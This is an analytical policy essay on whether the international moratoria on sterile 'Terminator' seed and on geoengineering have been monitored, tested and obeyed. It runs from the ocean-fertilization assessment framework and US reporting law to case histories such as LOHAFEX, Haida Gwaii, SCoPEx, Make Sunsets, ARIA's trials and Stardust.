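Ocean fertilization is the only kind of geoengineering for which governments have agreed how to review an experiment. They did so on 14 October 2010, two weeks before the Nagoya decision, in the London Convention and London Protocol's *Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010). The 2013 amendment relies on this framework and repeats its tests for genuine science. The rest of the procedure explains how a government is supposed to get from a proposal to a decision:

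1. The governments involved agree on which of them will lead. Several may have a connection to the experiment, through the ship's flag, the port where it loads the iron, the funding or the scientists. If the experiment would take place in waters under one member's jurisdiction, that member leads.
2. The lead government checks whether the proposal is ocean fertilization and whether it is science. A proposal that fails goes no further unless the scientists revise it. The government informs the treaties' secretariat when it finishes this step.
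3. The scientists describe what they will add, how much and where, and justify the site. They must also write an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the consequences they expect, and mark out the whole region where they might detect changes. That region can be much larger than the patch they fertilize.
4. The government estimates where the added material will go and what it will do to marine life. It then grades each risk by probability and severity. In the framework's sample grid, a severe consequence with a low probability still counts as a medium or high risk.
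5. The government sets conditions to reduce the risks, such as limits on season, place or quantity. It also needs a plan for what to do if the impact hypothesis proves wrong, which may include stopping the experiment.
6. The government consults the affected countries and decides. If the risks or uncertainties are unacceptable, it rejects the proposal or sends it back. An approval covers a fixed area and period.
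7. Monitoring tests the predictions, and the results go to other countries through the secretariat.

Under IMO's *Assessment Framework*, every experiment should go through the entire procedure, whatever its size, though a small one needs less information. A government may not set its own threshold to exempt some experiments. This is stricter than the Convention's treatment of small studies and leaves less to argue about, since nobody has to decide what "small" means.

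The weak point is that each government reviews the experiments it is responsible for, including ones it may have paid for. The secretariat receives and catalogues documents but cannot reject an assessment. The procedure is also not binding, because the members wrote it with "should" throughout.

No government is known to have taken a proposal through all the framework's steps, and scientists have not run a new iron experiment at sea since the members adopted it. IMO hosts a prototype online library on how to apply the framework, including slides that an observer organisation prepared to help remove researchers' doubts about its purpose. These doubts suggest that some scientists saw the framework as an obstacle, but a lack of money or interest may also explain why there have been no new experiments.

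In 2013, the members of the London Convention and London Protocol agreed that the framework would continue to apply to all of them until the amendment took effect. By 2024 this was open to negotiation. The draft resolution from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering gave two bracketed alternatives for the status of the older resolutions among members of the London Convention, "apply" and "remain relevant". The choice matters most for the United States, which belongs to the Convention but not to the Protocol.

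### Campaigners, journalists and public records

Outsiders have done most of the monitoring. For sterile seeds, they could use patent records, which governments keep for other reasons. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, years before a product could reach farmers, so a small campaign group was able to count new sterile-seed patents in 1999. But companies patent many inventions they never use, so a rising count does not show that anyone is breaking the moratorium.

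Field-trial registers are better evidence. The European Union publishes a summary of each application to test an engineered plant outdoors, and the US Department of Agriculture publishes the permits it grants. Members of the Cartagena Protocol must also report to a shared online database within 15 days of approving an engineered crop that may be traded for food or animal feed. The main gap is commercial secrecy. In the United States, applicants can withhold the names of the genes they are testing, so a reader may see a trial of engineered cotton without learning what the engineering does.

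Geoengineering has no comparable registers, so campaigners built their own. ETC Group and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung run a public map of projects around the world, and Ocean Visions keeps a list of trials at sea. In October 2024 ETC Group counted more than 40 companies, most based in the United States, carrying out or planning projects in the open sea. Campaigners have a reason to report a high number, and "planning" is a broad term, but the count is plausible given OSPAR's later count of start-ups in the same field. ETC Group also asked the Convention's parties to make regular national reports compulsory, which would have made governments do the work that campaigners were doing.

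These lists depend on what companies and researchers choose to announce. Start-ups that need investors or sell carbon credits usually want publicity, and universities publish their work. Journalists find some of the unannounced projects, including the 2012 releases off Canada, which a newspaper revealed about three months later. A project whose backers wanted neither money nor recognition could still go unlisted.

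### What can be seen, and from where

Satellites can detect some geoengineering at sea. In 1999 researchers added iron to a patch of the Southern Ocean covering about 50 square kilometres. About six weeks later, a satellite that measures the colour of the sea showed the resulting plankton bloom, which currents had drawn out into a ribbon about 150 kilometres long. But clouds can hide a bloom, and dust or volcanic ash can cause one naturally. An image alone can't show whether a bloom was deliberate or who caused it, so investigators would still need records from ships or ports.

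Small tests in the atmosphere are much harder to spot. The Convention on Biological Diversity's secretariat noted in 2014 that tests of cloud brightening might have to be fairly large before satellites could detect any change in reflected sunlight. A balloon carrying a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide is even harder to spot. It would attract little attention because weather services already release balloons from about 900 sites worldwide, at most of them twice a day.

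| Activity | Signs beforehand | Signs during or afterwards | What outsiders may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile seed in field trials or on sale | Patents, permit applications | Seed on the market; saved grain that does not sprout | Trials in countries without permits; genes that applicants keep secret |
| Iron added to the open ocean | Ship, cargo, request for funding | A bloom that satellites may detect | Who caused the bloom; releases too small to produce one |
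| Cloud-brightening test | Notice or permit, where the law requires one | Spraying equipment, visible nearby | Any effect on the clouds, unless the test is large |
| Balloon releasing reflective particles | Notice, where the law requires one | Almost nothing | The launch itself, unless the operator announces it |

The seed moratorium is much easier to monitor than the geoengineering one, because most countries that grow engineered crops require a regulator to approve the seed before sale. A few people reading the regulators' registers could cover the main markets. Even if they missed a sale, farmers would discover the trait when they replanted their grain. Monitors would not see greenhouse work, but the moratorium does not cover it.

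Large geoengineering projects are easier to detect than small ones. Cooling the planet would take millions of tonnes of particles a year and a fleet of high-flying aircraft, which no government could hide. An experiment with a few kilograms of particles leaves almost no trace, so governments need somebody to tell them about it in advance. People also disagree most about what the moratorium allows when experiments are this small.

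### The American duty to report

The United States has a law of this kind, the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972. Anyone who deliberately tries to change the atmosphere must send the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) a first report at least 10 days before the activity begins and a final one within 45 days after it ends. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully fails to report risks a fine of up to $10,000. The law has no connection to the Convention. Congress passed it with cloud seeding in mind, but NOAA's lawyers have concluded that it also covers solar geoengineering.

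In a submission to NOAA, the environmental campaign group Friends of the Earth (2024) argued that operators had carried out many geoengineering activities in the United States without reporting them. It also wanted the Act to cover nearly all carbon removal, on the grounds that taking carbon dioxide out of the air changes the atmosphere's composition. The Act's wording gives this some support, but on that reading, people who plant trees to absorb carbon might also have to give NOAA ten days' notice.

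The best evidence on how the law works is *Weather Modification* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The auditors sampled 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's public database as of February 2025 and estimated that 78 percent of initial reports had at least one error or omission. About a third lacked the required map, and about another third had an incomplete one. Two operators had proof of sending reports that the auditors could not find in the database. In four of the ten states the auditors checked, state websites described activities that were missing from the database.

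Only four files concerned solar geoengineering, and NOAA had not labelled any of them as such. Its forms have hardly changed since 1974. NOAA uses them to ask for a map of the target area and of an untreated area for comparison, which makes sense for seeding clouds over one mountain range. But particles released into the upper atmosphere may affect the whole planet, leaving no untreated area to map.

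NOAA officials told GAO that they did not look for unreported activities and had never fined anyone. They once asked a solar geoengineering operator for overdue reports, but only after learning of its work from others. Karen Howard, who directed the audit, told Grist that NOAA staff "basically just throw" reports "into the database as is". NOAA accepted GAO's recommendations to check reports for completeness, improve the instructions and tell operators and local officials about the law. But it asked GAO to make clear that it oversees the reporting of weather modification, not the activities themselves.

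Even a complete report gives NOAA no power to stop a launch, and it may not reach the people living nearby. Officials in one city told the auditors that they had not known about the reporting system and had halted a solar geoengineering project for lack of information. In 2026 the leaders of a congressional committee raised a similar concern about a University of Washington cloud-brightening experiment. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *Babin, McCormick Request NOAA Briefing on Marine Cloud Brightening and Geoengineering Oversight*, the university had reportedly notified NOAA, but the leaders questioned whether it had properly informed the community.

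States have more power than NOAA over activities within their borders. All ten states with recent weather-modification activity require some form of approval. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida ban weather modification, and Florida also requires public airports to report aircraft equipped for it. These bans forbid some of the same activities as the geoengineering moratorium, with fines that can reach $100,000 per violation. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 more bills in the latest session, and one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026). The federation, which opposes the bans, attributes them largely to the false belief that the trails behind aircraft are secret chemical spraying.

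## Which experiments have tested the two moratoria?

A moratorium is tested when someone with money and equipment wants to do what governments have agreed to hold back. Nobody is known to have tested the seed moratorium in this way. For geoengineering, SRM360, a non-profit information service, lists 14 outdoor sunlight-reflection projects since 2008 in its *Outdoor Experiments Tracker*, including planned and cancelled ones. The tracker covers only methods that might cool the planet by at least 1°C, so it leaves out experiments at sea that aim to remove carbon.

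### Sterile seeds stayed indoors

The best-known report of a Terminator field trial was false. In November 1998, farmers in Karnataka, India, burned cotton that Monsanto and its Indian partner, Mahyco, were testing, because of rumours that it would produce sterile seed. The cotton had an added gene for insect resistance and nothing that affected germination. By 2001 an Indian seed company was selling unlicensed cotton with the same gene, which could not have happened if the seed had been sterile.

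In 2000, campaign groups reported that the British company Zeneca had grown plants with chemically controlled genes in British fields. This claim is harder to check. Such plants would have been closer to trait-specific GURTs than to sterile seed, and any trial would have taken place before the Nairobi decision.

Delta and Pine Land kept working on the technology after Monsanto's 1999 pledge. It said in 2000 that it still intended to sell it, and in 2001 the USDA licensed their jointly owned invention to the company. Delta and Pine Land grew engineered tobacco and cotton in greenhouses, where paragraph 23 does not apply, but published no results showing that the whole three-part switch worked in a crop. Monsanto bought the company in 2007.

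Publicly funded scientists studied sterility as a way to stop engineered genes from spreading. In 2001 a Finnish group described tobacco that could not reproduce unless the grower applied a treatment. Two years later, Canadian government researchers reported tobacco with one gene that stopped seed from germinating and a second that suppressed the first. The largest effort was Transcontainer, a European Union project that ran from 2006 to 2009 with about 5 million euros. Its researchers tried several containment methods in oilseed rape, sugar beet, grasses and trees, including sterility that growers could reverse. ETC Group called the results "zombie seeds" and argued that farmers would have to pay to revive their own harvest.

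There is no documented field trial of sterile-seed plants, before 2000 or since. A company could have kept a small trial secret, but it would have needed larger, more public trials before selling the seed. No regulator is known to have received an application, so no government has had to refuse one because of the moratorium.

Growers use a kind of sterility related to that of sterile seeds. In the 1990s the Belgian company Plant Genetic Systems engineered oilseed rape that makes no pollen, which helps breeders produce hybrid seed. Canadian regulators approved it, and farmers planted the hybrids widely. The hybrids are fertile because the other parent supplies a gene that restores pollen. Regulators did not treat this as a genetic use restriction technology (GURT), although the plants contain a toxin gene whose effect a second gene blocks.

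### LOHAFEX, 2009

The first experiment to test a Convention decision on geoengineering was LOHAFEX, which began eight months after Germany hosted the meeting that adopted the decision. In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town with about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate. Scientists from the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany and the National Institute of Oceanography in India planned to spread it in the South Atlantic.

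ETC Group and other campaigners argued that the experiment would violate the 2008 decision on ocean fertilization. The environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, who had called that decision a de facto moratorium, asked the research ministry to stop it. That ministry, which funded the institute, told the scientists to wait while outside experts reviewed the environmental risks and the law. On 26 January, with the ship already at sea, the ministry let them proceed.

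Germany and India were both parties to the Convention, and the environment ministry had the better argument from the text because the 2008 exemption covered small studies "within coastal waters" and the site was in the open ocean. Supporters stressed how small the experiment was and cited an October 2008 resolution in which the members of the London Convention allowed legitimate research without limiting it to the coast. A government that had agreed to both texts could choose which one to rely on.

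The scientists fertilized a patch of about 300 square kilometres twice, with two tonnes of iron each time, and studied it for 39 days. Plankton growth doubled. But the water contained too little silicon for diatoms, the glass-shelled algae that sink most readily, and small crustaceans ate much of the other plankton. About as much carbon sank inside the patch as outside it.

The result weakened the case for selling carbon credits from similar waters, and was the kind of evidence governments had asked for in Bonn. The moratorium had delayed the release for about two weeks and led one ministry to commission a review, but it did not stop the experiment. If it had, governments would know less about whether ocean fertilization works.

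### Haida Gwaii, 2012

The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation carried out the three releases that Canada disclosed to the Convention's secretariat. The company belonged to the village of Old Massett on the islands of Haida Gwaii, off British Columbia, and the villagers had lent it more than two million Canadian dollars. Its chief scientist, Russ George, had earlier run Planktos. In July 2012 a chartered fishing boat spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate and some iron oxide in the Pacific, roughly 300 kilometres west of the islands.

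The company said the iron would feed plankton and so bring back salmon, and it also hoped to sell carbon credits. Satellites showed a bloom covering thousands of square kilometres. The team took measurements from ships and underwater gliders, but with only one bloom and no comparable untreated patch, it could not determine how much the iron contributed. More salmon returned to some rivers the next year, but salmon runs vary a great deal even without added iron.

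The Guardian published the story in October 2012, while the Convention's parties were meeting in Hyderabad. Campaigners called the release a violation of the moratorium. Canada was a party to the Convention, but its officials applied national law, which requires a permit for disposing of material at sea. Investigators searched the company's offices in March 2013. No prosecution appears in public records. The company removed George as a director that year and made no further releases.

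The members of the London Convention and London Protocol expressed "grave concern" within weeks of the disclosure and agreed on their binding amendment a year later. The Haida Gwaii release therefore helped to produce stricter rules at sea, although the Convention on Biological Diversity had not prevented it. That convention's text was addressed to governments, so it did little to restrain a village company whose government either did not know of its plans or did not act on them. The company maintained that it had told federal officials beforehand.

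### Alkalinity in 2025 and 2026

Since then, most of the money for marine carbon removal has gone into making seawater more alkaline. ETC Group told delegates in 2024 that at least half of the companies it had counted were already selling carbon credits.

Planetary Technologies, a Canadian company, adds magnesium hydroxide, an antacid, to water that a power station discharges into Halifax harbour. In June 2025 a private registry issued it credits for just over 600 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which the company described as the first verified credits for this method. Canada is a party to the Convention and has supported the London Protocol's amendment, but neither text stopped the sale. The 2008 ban on selling offsets from small studies applies only to ocean fertilization. The 2010 paragraph probably covers adding alkalinity, at least on a large scale, because the aim is to store carbon from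 the air, but it includes no ban on selling offsets.

In August 2025, scientists from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts released about 65,000 litres of sodium hydroxide solution, mixed with a red dye, in the Gulf of Maine. They had a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the national ocean-dumping law. They tracked the dyed water with ships and underwater vehicles, measured how much carbon dioxide it absorbed, and checked samples of plankton and fish larvae for harm. Early results in 2026 suggested that the patch took up around ten tonnes of carbon without detectable harm to marine life. The United States is not a party to the Convention, and the permit did not depend on the moratorium.

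A group of scientists called Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions wants to resume iron experiments and has proposed a trial in the north-east Pacific. The group describes the trial as non-commercial, with much longer monitoring than earlier studies had, and it too would need an American permit. The release off Haida Gwaii is still the most recent documented addition of iron on that scale.

### Two balloons that never flew

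The first British project, SPICE, was to test equipment rather than particles. In autumn 2011, publicly funded researchers from several universities planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose. They wanted to learn how a tethered hose behaves in the wind, because a much longer one might someday carry particles to a height of 20 kilometres.

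More than 50 organisations, led by ETC Group, cited the moratorium in asking the British government to cancel the test. The research council that funded SPICE postponed the flight in September 2011 so that the team could consult the public further. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called it off. He said he did so because there were no rules for tests of this kind, and because two people involved in the project had applied for a patent on the delivery system without most of the team knowing.

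The United Kingdom was a party, but its government did not invoke the moratorium, which probably did not apply because a few bathtubs of water cannot dim sunlight or harm wildlife. The campaigners objected to what the hose was for. They could cite the moratorium, but the patent dispute did more to end the project.

The American project SCoPEx took longer to end. SRM360's *SCoPEx* describes the plan, which Harvard researchers first proposed in 2014. They would send up a balloon with propellers and instruments, release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, and measure how the plume mixed and spread. They would then compare the measurements with computer models. Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee to review the plan.

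The team scheduled a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. It would have tested only the balloon and its instruments, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the research would lead towards a technology with unacceptable risks. In March the advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight.

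SRM360 attributes the cancellation to the Swedish government and treats the Saami Council's part in it as speculation. The state owns the space corporation, so both accounts of who decided may be partly right. The Swedish authorities did not rule that the moratorium forbade the flight, and such a ruling would have been hard to justify because the balloon was not going to release anything.

Harvard ended SCoPEx in March 2024. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, a guide from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that the Indigenous Environmental Network welcomed the decision and called sunlight reflection a violation of indigenous rights. Data on how particles mix could not have answered that objection. Members of SCoPEx's advisory committee, by contrast, argued in the journal *Science* that standard rules, made in advance, would ease the tensions around small experiments.

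### Make Sunsets and Mexico

In April 2022, while Harvard was still consulting, Luke Iseman, a founder of the start-up Make Sunsets, launched two weather balloons from the Mexican state of Baja California. Each contained a few grams of sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective droplets in the upper atmosphere. Iseman had no instruments to show how high the balloons went or where the gas ended up, so the launches produced no useful data. The company wanted to sell "cooling credits". *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, published by Geoengineering Monitor, a site that campaigns against the technology, reports that the company had no consent from the Mexican government or local communities.

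MIT Technology Review revealed the launches in December 2022. On 13 January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that the country would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It cited the precautionary principle, the lack of international supervision and the Convention's 2010 moratorium. This is the clearest case of a government using that moratorium against a particular operator.

Mexico's announcement came nine months after the launches and was a statement of intent, not a law. Make Sunsets cancelled its plans for more flights there and moved to the United States, which is not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The Mexican government could keep the company out of Mexico but could do nothing about flights from Nevada whose particles might drift over Mexico.

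Poulin reports that Make Sunsets launched balloons in Nevada and California over the following two years and was still launching in February 2026. In April 2025 the EPA demanded information from the company, which disclosed that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released more than a hundred million times as much.

The company claims, however, that one gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year, which would mean that the 0.1 tons it released offset roughly 100,000 tonnes for a year. Geoengineering Monitor objects that the company has given no scientific evidence for this claim. Many researchers who want outdoor experiments also oppose the company because they think it discredits more careful work. The EPA has not announced a ban on the flights.

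A British test drew much less attention. In September 2022 the independent researcher Andrew Lockley and a small team used a balloon to release a few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide over southern England. They called the project SATAN, for Stratospheric Aerosol Transport and Nucleation, and mainly wanted to test a cheap balloon they could recover and reuse. A press report made the test public the following March. The United Kingdom was a party with publicly stated rules for research, but the government took no known action under the moratorium. The release was small enough for Lockley to claim the exemption, but the exemption requires an assessment beforehand, and there was no public one.

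### Brightening clouds in Queensland and California

Australian scientists began working on the idea of spraying seawater over the Great Barrier Reef in 2016, and have done so for several summers since 2020. They aim to shade and cool the reef during heatwaves, when corals expel the algae they live on. They filter seawater and force it through hundreds of tiny nozzles on a barge. The droplets evaporate and leave salt crystals, which should help clouds form with more, smaller drops and so reflect more sunlight. The researchers have measured how far the plume travels, whether the particles reach the clouds and whether the clouds change.

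Australia is a party to the Convention and pays for most of the programme. Its authorities have treated the work as reef protection, not as an attempt to alter the climate. The 2010 definition partly supports them because it refers to a large scale. Campaigners reply that ships could use the same nozzles to cool whole regions. Australia could defend its spraying as a small study in a controlled setting, with local effects that last hours. It has not reported making that argument to the Convention, and the other parties have not asked it to stop spraying.

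University of Washington researchers began an experiment with a similar sprayer in April 2024 on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that serves as a museum in Alameda, California. They planned short bursts of salt spray to measure how the particles behaved in sea air, without trying to brighten any clouds. City officials learned about the experiment from The New York Times, according to Poulin, and told the university to stop. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk, but the council voted unanimously against letting the experiment resume.

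Several council members objected to the secrecy, and the city said the project breached the museum's lease. The Convention's text played no part in the decision. When the primer was written, the university had not announced any plan to continue the project outdoors. Local refusal can be very effective in a case like Alameda's, because a city controls its waterfront and a ship needs a place to moor. It is less effective against a balloon company, which can drive to the next county.

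### Britain pays for outdoor experiments

The field has become more open since the Alameda vote. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days in October 2026 to discuss deliberately intervening in the climate. Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit, organised the meeting. Participants disagreed over money, rules and whether anyone should ever deploy the technology.

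The largest public programme with outdoor experiments is British. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund high-risk research, is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes five outdoor projects, which are very different in scale and exposure:

- In the Canadian Arctic, a team pumps seawater on top of the ice in winter, where it freezes and thickens the ice. The first area covers 0.1 square kilometres, and later ones may reach 1 square kilometre if local communities support it.
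- Australian researchers are continuing the cloud-brightening work at the Great Barrier Reef.
- A British team wants to produce bursts of sea spray lasting 5 to 10 minutes, with outdoor work starting no earlier than 2028.
- Another British team plans to use small drones to charge a patch of fog about the size of a football field in winter 2027, and to measure whether the droplets change.
- A glider would take milligrams of mineral dust to the upper atmosphere in a container, expose them to the air there and bring them all back.

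Only the Arctic project had started new outdoor trials under the programme by April 2026. *Exploring Climate Cooling*, an update by the programme's director (Symes, 2026), reported that the Australian team planned further outdoor work and that the other three were still assessing possible sites. None had a confirmed location in the United Kingdom.

The Arctic trial began in January 2026 at Cambridge Bay, in the Canadian territory of Nunavut. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (2026) describes a plan for three winters of pumping, from 2026 to 2028. The team, led by the Centre for Climate Repair in Cambridge with the company Real Ice, is testing whether thicker ice survives longer into summer and how the pumping affects life under the ice. The project has the largest grant in the programme, £9.9 million over 42 months.

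ARIA's rules resemble the moratorium's exemption for small studies but are more detailed. The effects of each experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Independent experts assess the environmental and legal issues, and ARIA publishes the assessments before work starts. The team must consult local people, who can ask for changes. A committee of outside specialists then recommends whether to proceed. The committee made its recommendation on the Arctic project on 9 December 2025, and ARIA's chief executive replied by letter nine days later (ARIA, 2025). According to ARIA, a Canadian law firm had concluded that the project had all the permits it needed for the 2026 season.

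ARIA also keeps the final decision. Its chief executive may overrule the committee, although the agency promises to publish the committee's letter and explain any departure from it. ARIA is therefore regulating itself, but it is much more open than Lockley or Make Sunsets were. Opponents can fairly object that the agency paying for the experiments should not also approve them, though supporters can reply that the Convention's parties have left nobody else to do it.

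A literal reading of the 2010 footnote might leave the ice project outside the moratorium altogether, because thicker ice reflects sunlight after it has reached the surface. On a broader reading, the project fits the exemption fairly well. Canada and the United Kingdom are both parties, but neither is known to have reported to the Convention which reading it follows.

The glider experiment is easier to justify because nothing leaves the container. SPICE would have sprayed only water, and the objection to both experiments is about how someone might later use the results. The British cloud team's experiment is harder to justify because it would deliberately release spray and study its effect on real clouds. But the spray would be seawater, in amounts too small for anyone to notice a change in the clouds.

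### Stardust

Stardust Solutions intends to develop a system that governments can buy and use, which ARIA rules out doing. Three Israeli physicists founded the company in 2023, and it has raised $75 million (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It is registered in Delaware and based near Tel Aviv, and it has hired lobbyists in Washington.

Whether Stardust has experimented outdoors depends on the definition of an experiment. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, a 2023 investor presentation obtained by Politico described low-altitude tests with "test particles". The company told SRM360 that it was checking measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke seen at air shows, and was not experimenting with sunlight reflection. SRM360 lists the tests anyway, because the company was testing equipment outdoors to develop the technology. The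 public did not know about the tests before Politico's report.

The company later planned to fly a modified jet at about 18 kilometres and draw air inside, where its particles would react without being released. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter's review of the year, gave April 2026 as the start date for the flights. By the time SRM360 updated its entry, the company reportedly had no current plans for outdoor tests. The reason is not public, but the moratorium is unlikely to be the cause, since even its strictest supporters would struggle to call a sealed test a release.

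In May 2026 Stardust disclosed that its particles are spheres of amorphous silica, half a micron across, some with a core of calcium carbonate (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). Until then, scientists who wanted to study the particles had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The company published six papers, most written with university researchers. An earlier investor presentation projected full deployment as soon as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, though Stardust says the presentation is out of date.

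Stardust has also written its own 14-page set of principles, which include safe materials, systems that operators can scale up or down, and precise monitoring (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). The company's leaders say they would allow deployment only if a national government decided that it was safe and necessary.

That condition is weaker than the moratorium's because a single government could meet it by deciding for itself, even though the particles would spread over countries that had decided the opposite. Shuchi Talati, who leads a non-profit working to include poorer countries in these debates, told Hiar that companies cannot set their own standards and then certify that they meet them. Stardust's reply, in effect, is that it has nobody else to ask. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) similarly notes that countries have not agreed on who would decide on or control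 deployment. It describes two studies of how such negotiations might go, in which politics and rivalry mattered more than the climate, and scientific experts were often overlooked.

Neither Israel, which is a party to the Convention, nor the United States, which is not, has publicly cited the moratorium in telling Stardust to hold back. Stardust has not broken the moratorium's terms as long as it releases nothing, because they cover geoengineering activities but not patents, fundraising or the design of particles. A government offering Stardust a contract would be the real test of the moratorium.

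### Bans in American states

State legislatures have passed the only outright bans on geoengineering in the United States. Tennessee adopted one in April 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. In *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, Hester and Segall (2026) argue for permits instead. They count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, most of which failed.

Unlike the Convention's parties, the Florida legislature made the offence a felony and gave officials powers to enforce it. It also did not exempt small experiments, so a scientist releasing a few grams of harmless dust to study how it drifts could face the same law as a company trying to cool the planet. The state set up a website for people to report suspicious activity in the sky. According to Hester and Segall, Florida has documented no violations, and its environment department had received no applications for weather modification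 in 68 years.

These laws show that a legislature can go far beyond the Convention without relying on it. Much of their support came from the belief that aircraft are secretly spraying the sky, although some legislators had ordinary worries about property and consent. No documented geoengineering experiment has stopped because of a state ban. Make Sunsets launches from Nevada and California, which have no such ban, and the Alameda council acted under its own powers.

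Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, with just under 60,000 people, chose to require permits. In summer 2026 the company Rainmaker tested cloud seeding near the town of Homer, which surprised residents and local officials. On 20 October the borough assembly adopted a law requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose the plan and get permission, or pay a fine. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), Craig Segall, who also co-wrote the paper on permits, called this a world first. Several western states already license cloud seeding, so the new part is that the borough also requires permits for experiments meant to affect the global climate.

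A borough can do no more than require a permit for launches on its own territory. But the borough has specified who decides and required operators to ask permission first, which the Convention's parties did not do in 2010.

### How each case ended

Sorting the cases requires some judgement. No government is known to have reported using the 2010 exemption, so the table counts an experiment as allowed under it if officials permitted or funded the work on similar terms. "Ignored" means the operator went ahead without regard to the moratorium, even if it had a permit under national law or worked in a country outside the Convention.

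| Outcome | Case | Country and status | Released outdoors | Who cited the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the moratorium, in part | Further Make Sunsets flights in Mexico, 2023 | Mexico, party | A few grams of sulphur dioxide in 2022, before the announced ban | The Mexican government |
| Stopped by something else | SPICE, 2011–2012: patent dispute and lack of rules | United Kingdom, party | Nothing | Campaigners |
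| Stopped by something else | SCoPEx, 2021–2024: local and indigenous opposition | Sweden, party; run from the United States | Nothing | Campaigners |
| Stopped by something else | Alameda, 2024: city council vote | United States, not a party | Sea-salt spray | No official |
| Allowed under the exemption, or on similar terms | LOHAFEX, 2009, under the 2008 decision | Germany and India, parties | About 4 tonnes of iron | The German environment ministry |
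| Allowed under the exemption, or on similar terms | Great Barrier Reef, since 2020 | Australia, party | Seawater spray | Campaigners |
| Allowed under the exemption, or on similar terms | ARIA's Arctic ice trial, since 2026 | Canada and United Kingdom, parties | Seawater pumped over 0.1 square kilometres of ice at first | No official |
| Ignored it | Haida Gwaii, 2012 | Canada, party | About 100 tonnes of iron sulphate | Campaigners; Canada used its own dumping law |
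| Ignored it | SATAN, 2022 | United Kingdom, party | A few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide | No official |
| Ignored it | Make Sunsets in Nevada and California, since 2023 | United States, not a party | About 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide by 2025 | No US official |
| Ignored it | Alkalinity in Halifax harbour, since 2023 | Canada, party | Magnesium hydroxide | No official |
| Ignored it | Alkalinity in the Gulf of Maine, 2025 | United States, not a party | About 65,000 litres of sodium hydroxide solution | No official |
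| Not yet tested | Sterile seed | No application known in any country | Nothing documented | Does not arise |
| Not yet tested | Stardust's own particles | Israel, party; United States, not a party | None known | No official |

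## Did the moratoria cause the restraint?

Nobody sells sterile seed, and nobody has tried to cool the planet, but both might also be true if the Convention's parties had never adopted either moratorium. A moratorium deserves credit only for the difference it made, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

If a moratorium caused the restraint, we would expect developers to have been making progress before it and to have slowed down afterwards. We would expect them to have carried on more freely in the United States, which is outside the Convention, and someone with the power to stop a project to have cited the moratorium as a reason. If something else caused the restraint, we would expect developers to have held back before the decision and in the United States too, and to have stopped at stages the moratoria never covered, such as greenhouse work or aircraft design.

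A lack of documents is only weak evidence that a moratorium had no effect, because a company that expects a refusal does not apply and leaves no record. Maas warned in Verfassungsblog that people looking back at a technology nobody built tend to assume it was never viable, and overlook decisions not to build it out of concern about risk, treaties or public pressure.

### Why nobody sold sterile seed

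Two of the largest firms gave up sterile seed before the parties adopted paragraph 23 in May 2000. AstraZeneca wrote to the Convention in June 1999 that it would not sell sterile seed, according to ETC Group (1999), and Monsanto made its pledge that October. ETC Group attributed Monsanto's retreat to the damage the technology had done to the company's public image. But AstraZeneca wrote to the Convention in the same month that the Convention's scientific advisers met, so the negotiations may have influenced at least one company before they produced a text.

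Delta and Pine Land is a better test, because it never made a pledge. In the American Seed Trade Association's *Protecting Technology and Encouraging Development* (1999), published sixteen months before the decision, the company expected a product in "a few years" and acknowledged that no such plant had ever grown in a field. In its *Form 10-K* (2000), an annual report for investors filed six months after the decision, it estimated that a product was "several years" away and said that further development was under way. Wright and Clark's *Terminator Genes* later quoted Harry Collins, the vice president in charge of the work, as saying, "We never stopped." In its *Form 10-K* (2006), the company again estimated several years. Neither annual report mentions the Convention in its account of the technology.

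George, Danciu and colleagues (2024) write in *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* that the moratorium left research alone but halted short-term commercial plans. That is hard to reconcile with the estimates of the only firm openly trying to sell the seed, which put a product years away before the decision and still years away six years later.

The moratorium did not keep the company from testing in American fields either. No trial is on record, probably because the company had nothing ready to plant. Melvin Oliver, the lead inventor, told Wright and Clark that the system had blocked germination in all of his tobacco seed in 2000. Collins admitted that moving the system to cotton was harder, partly because the company wanted a trigger other than tetracycline.

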